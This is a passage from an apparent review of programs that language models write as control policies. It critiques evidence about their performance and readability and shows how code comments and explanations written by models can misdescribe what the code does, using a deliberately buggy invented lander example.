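Guo and colleagues emphasize the landings, but this comparison is weak. The figures in the program column seem to describe the single best program, and the search scored each program on only ten episodes. If the success rates also come from ten episodes, the program's lead is one landing. With a smaller search budget, their method averaged 40%.

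They judge readability by the program's length, 59 lines, and by its printed excerpt. They write that the longer search shortened the code from 80 lines to 59, but their table gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search. By the table's count, the longer search produced a better but longer program.

Hu and colleagues asked twenty graduate students with computer science backgrounds to review the programs. The students reported that they could understand them and found the comments especially helpful. The paper doesn't describe a test of whether the students understood the programs correctly. It also doesn't mention a version without comments, which would show how much the comments helped.

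Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, used a much stronger model. Codex, a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra, read the source code of each simulated task, wrote a policy, and revised it after trial runs. Its programs outperformed standard reinforcement learning baselines on 15 of 16 tasks. When Codex had to control simulated running robots using only recorded data, its programs averaged 59.9 points, compared with 80.6 for the best learning algorithm.

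Zhang and colleagues themselves inspected some of the programs and explained their rules. In a StarCraft battle, for example, a long-range unit retreats when the nearest enemy of one type comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 for a few steps after the unit's last attack. Each rule is clear, but the reader has to know when the unit last attacked to apply it. *HuGo* (2026), in which a language model writes programs for a humanoid robot, also lets policies store information between steps.

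One of Codex's programs, written to control a running robot from 10,000 recorded steps, relied on *kernel regression* more than on rules. This method compares the current state with stored examples and calculates the action from the most similar ones. The code can be short and tidy, but the behaviour depends on the stored numbers. If the program keeps all 10,000 steps, a person would need 10,000 comparisons to work out one action. A designer who wants readable rules therefore has to ask for them explicitly and forbid such methods.

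Ye and colleagues found that prompts had a limited effect on the readability of ordinary generated Python code. Readability was most strongly linked to prompts that specified the function's inputs and outputs, things to avoid, and the desired style. Even the most readable answers often had needlessly complex logic or comments that merely repeated the code.

### When names and comments are wrong

Names and comments don't affect what a program does, so a program can work even when they are false. LILO's language model described one drawing subroutine as doubling a length that actually stays constant. Grand and colleagues suggest the model had carried over a phrase from an earlier description. The model also named two polygon-drawing subroutines after moving and rotating in a loop, which is accurate but doesn't tell the reader what they draw.

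A wrong comment can be hard to spot when the code looks tidy. The lander program of Guo and colleagues divides the descent into phases, each with a comment. Here is an invented program in the same style:

```
# Phase 1, high altitude: brake only if falling fast
if height > 0.6:
    if fall_speed > 1.0: return main_engine
# Phase 2, low altitude: soft touchdown
if fall_speed > 0.2: return main_engine
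return do_nothing
```

Suppose the craft is at a height of 0.9 and falling at 0.5. The program fires the main engine. It lacks an "else" before the second phase, so a craft at high altitude that passes the first check goes on to the "low altitude" rule. Someone who trusts the comments will wrongly predict that the craft does nothing, because it's high up and not falling fast.

A comment can also be partly right. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents programs that choose which factory job to do next. One rule prioritizes the job with the most work remaining if

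```
1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0
```

The paper explains that the rule applies when many operations are available (high AO) and their durations vary little (low ST). It also proposes checking that explanations written by language models mention only concepts in the program and get the direction of each effect right.

This explanation would pass that check, but it can still lead to wrong predictions. Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1, with AO at 0.9 and ST at 0.3. The explanation suggests that the rule applies, but if LD is 0 and both AM and JD are 1, the sum is −0.152 and the rule doesn't apply. A stricter check would be to predict the program's choice in many states from the explanation and count the errors.

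Language models may be especially likely to write plausible comments that don't fit the code. Kohler and colleagues suspect that when a model explains a game-playing policy, it relies on information about the game learned in training. If so, its comments would describe how a sensible policy plays, and would be least reliable where the actual policy does something odd. Readable code can also be incorrect. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in readability scores between answers that passed their tests and answers that failed.

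Software can check some comments. In the lander program, a line under the second comment could stop the program whenever the height is above 0.6, which would expose the missing "else" on the first high descent. A comment about purpose, such as "soft touchdown", requires a different test, like measuring the speed at landing.

Researchers could test how much readers rely on comments by giving three groups the same policy, one with accurate comments, one with wrong comments and one with none, and asking each group to predict the policy's actions. If the group with wrong comments predicted worst but rated the program as highly as the group with accurate comments did, ratings like those of the 20 graduate students would be weak evidence of whether readers understood the programs.
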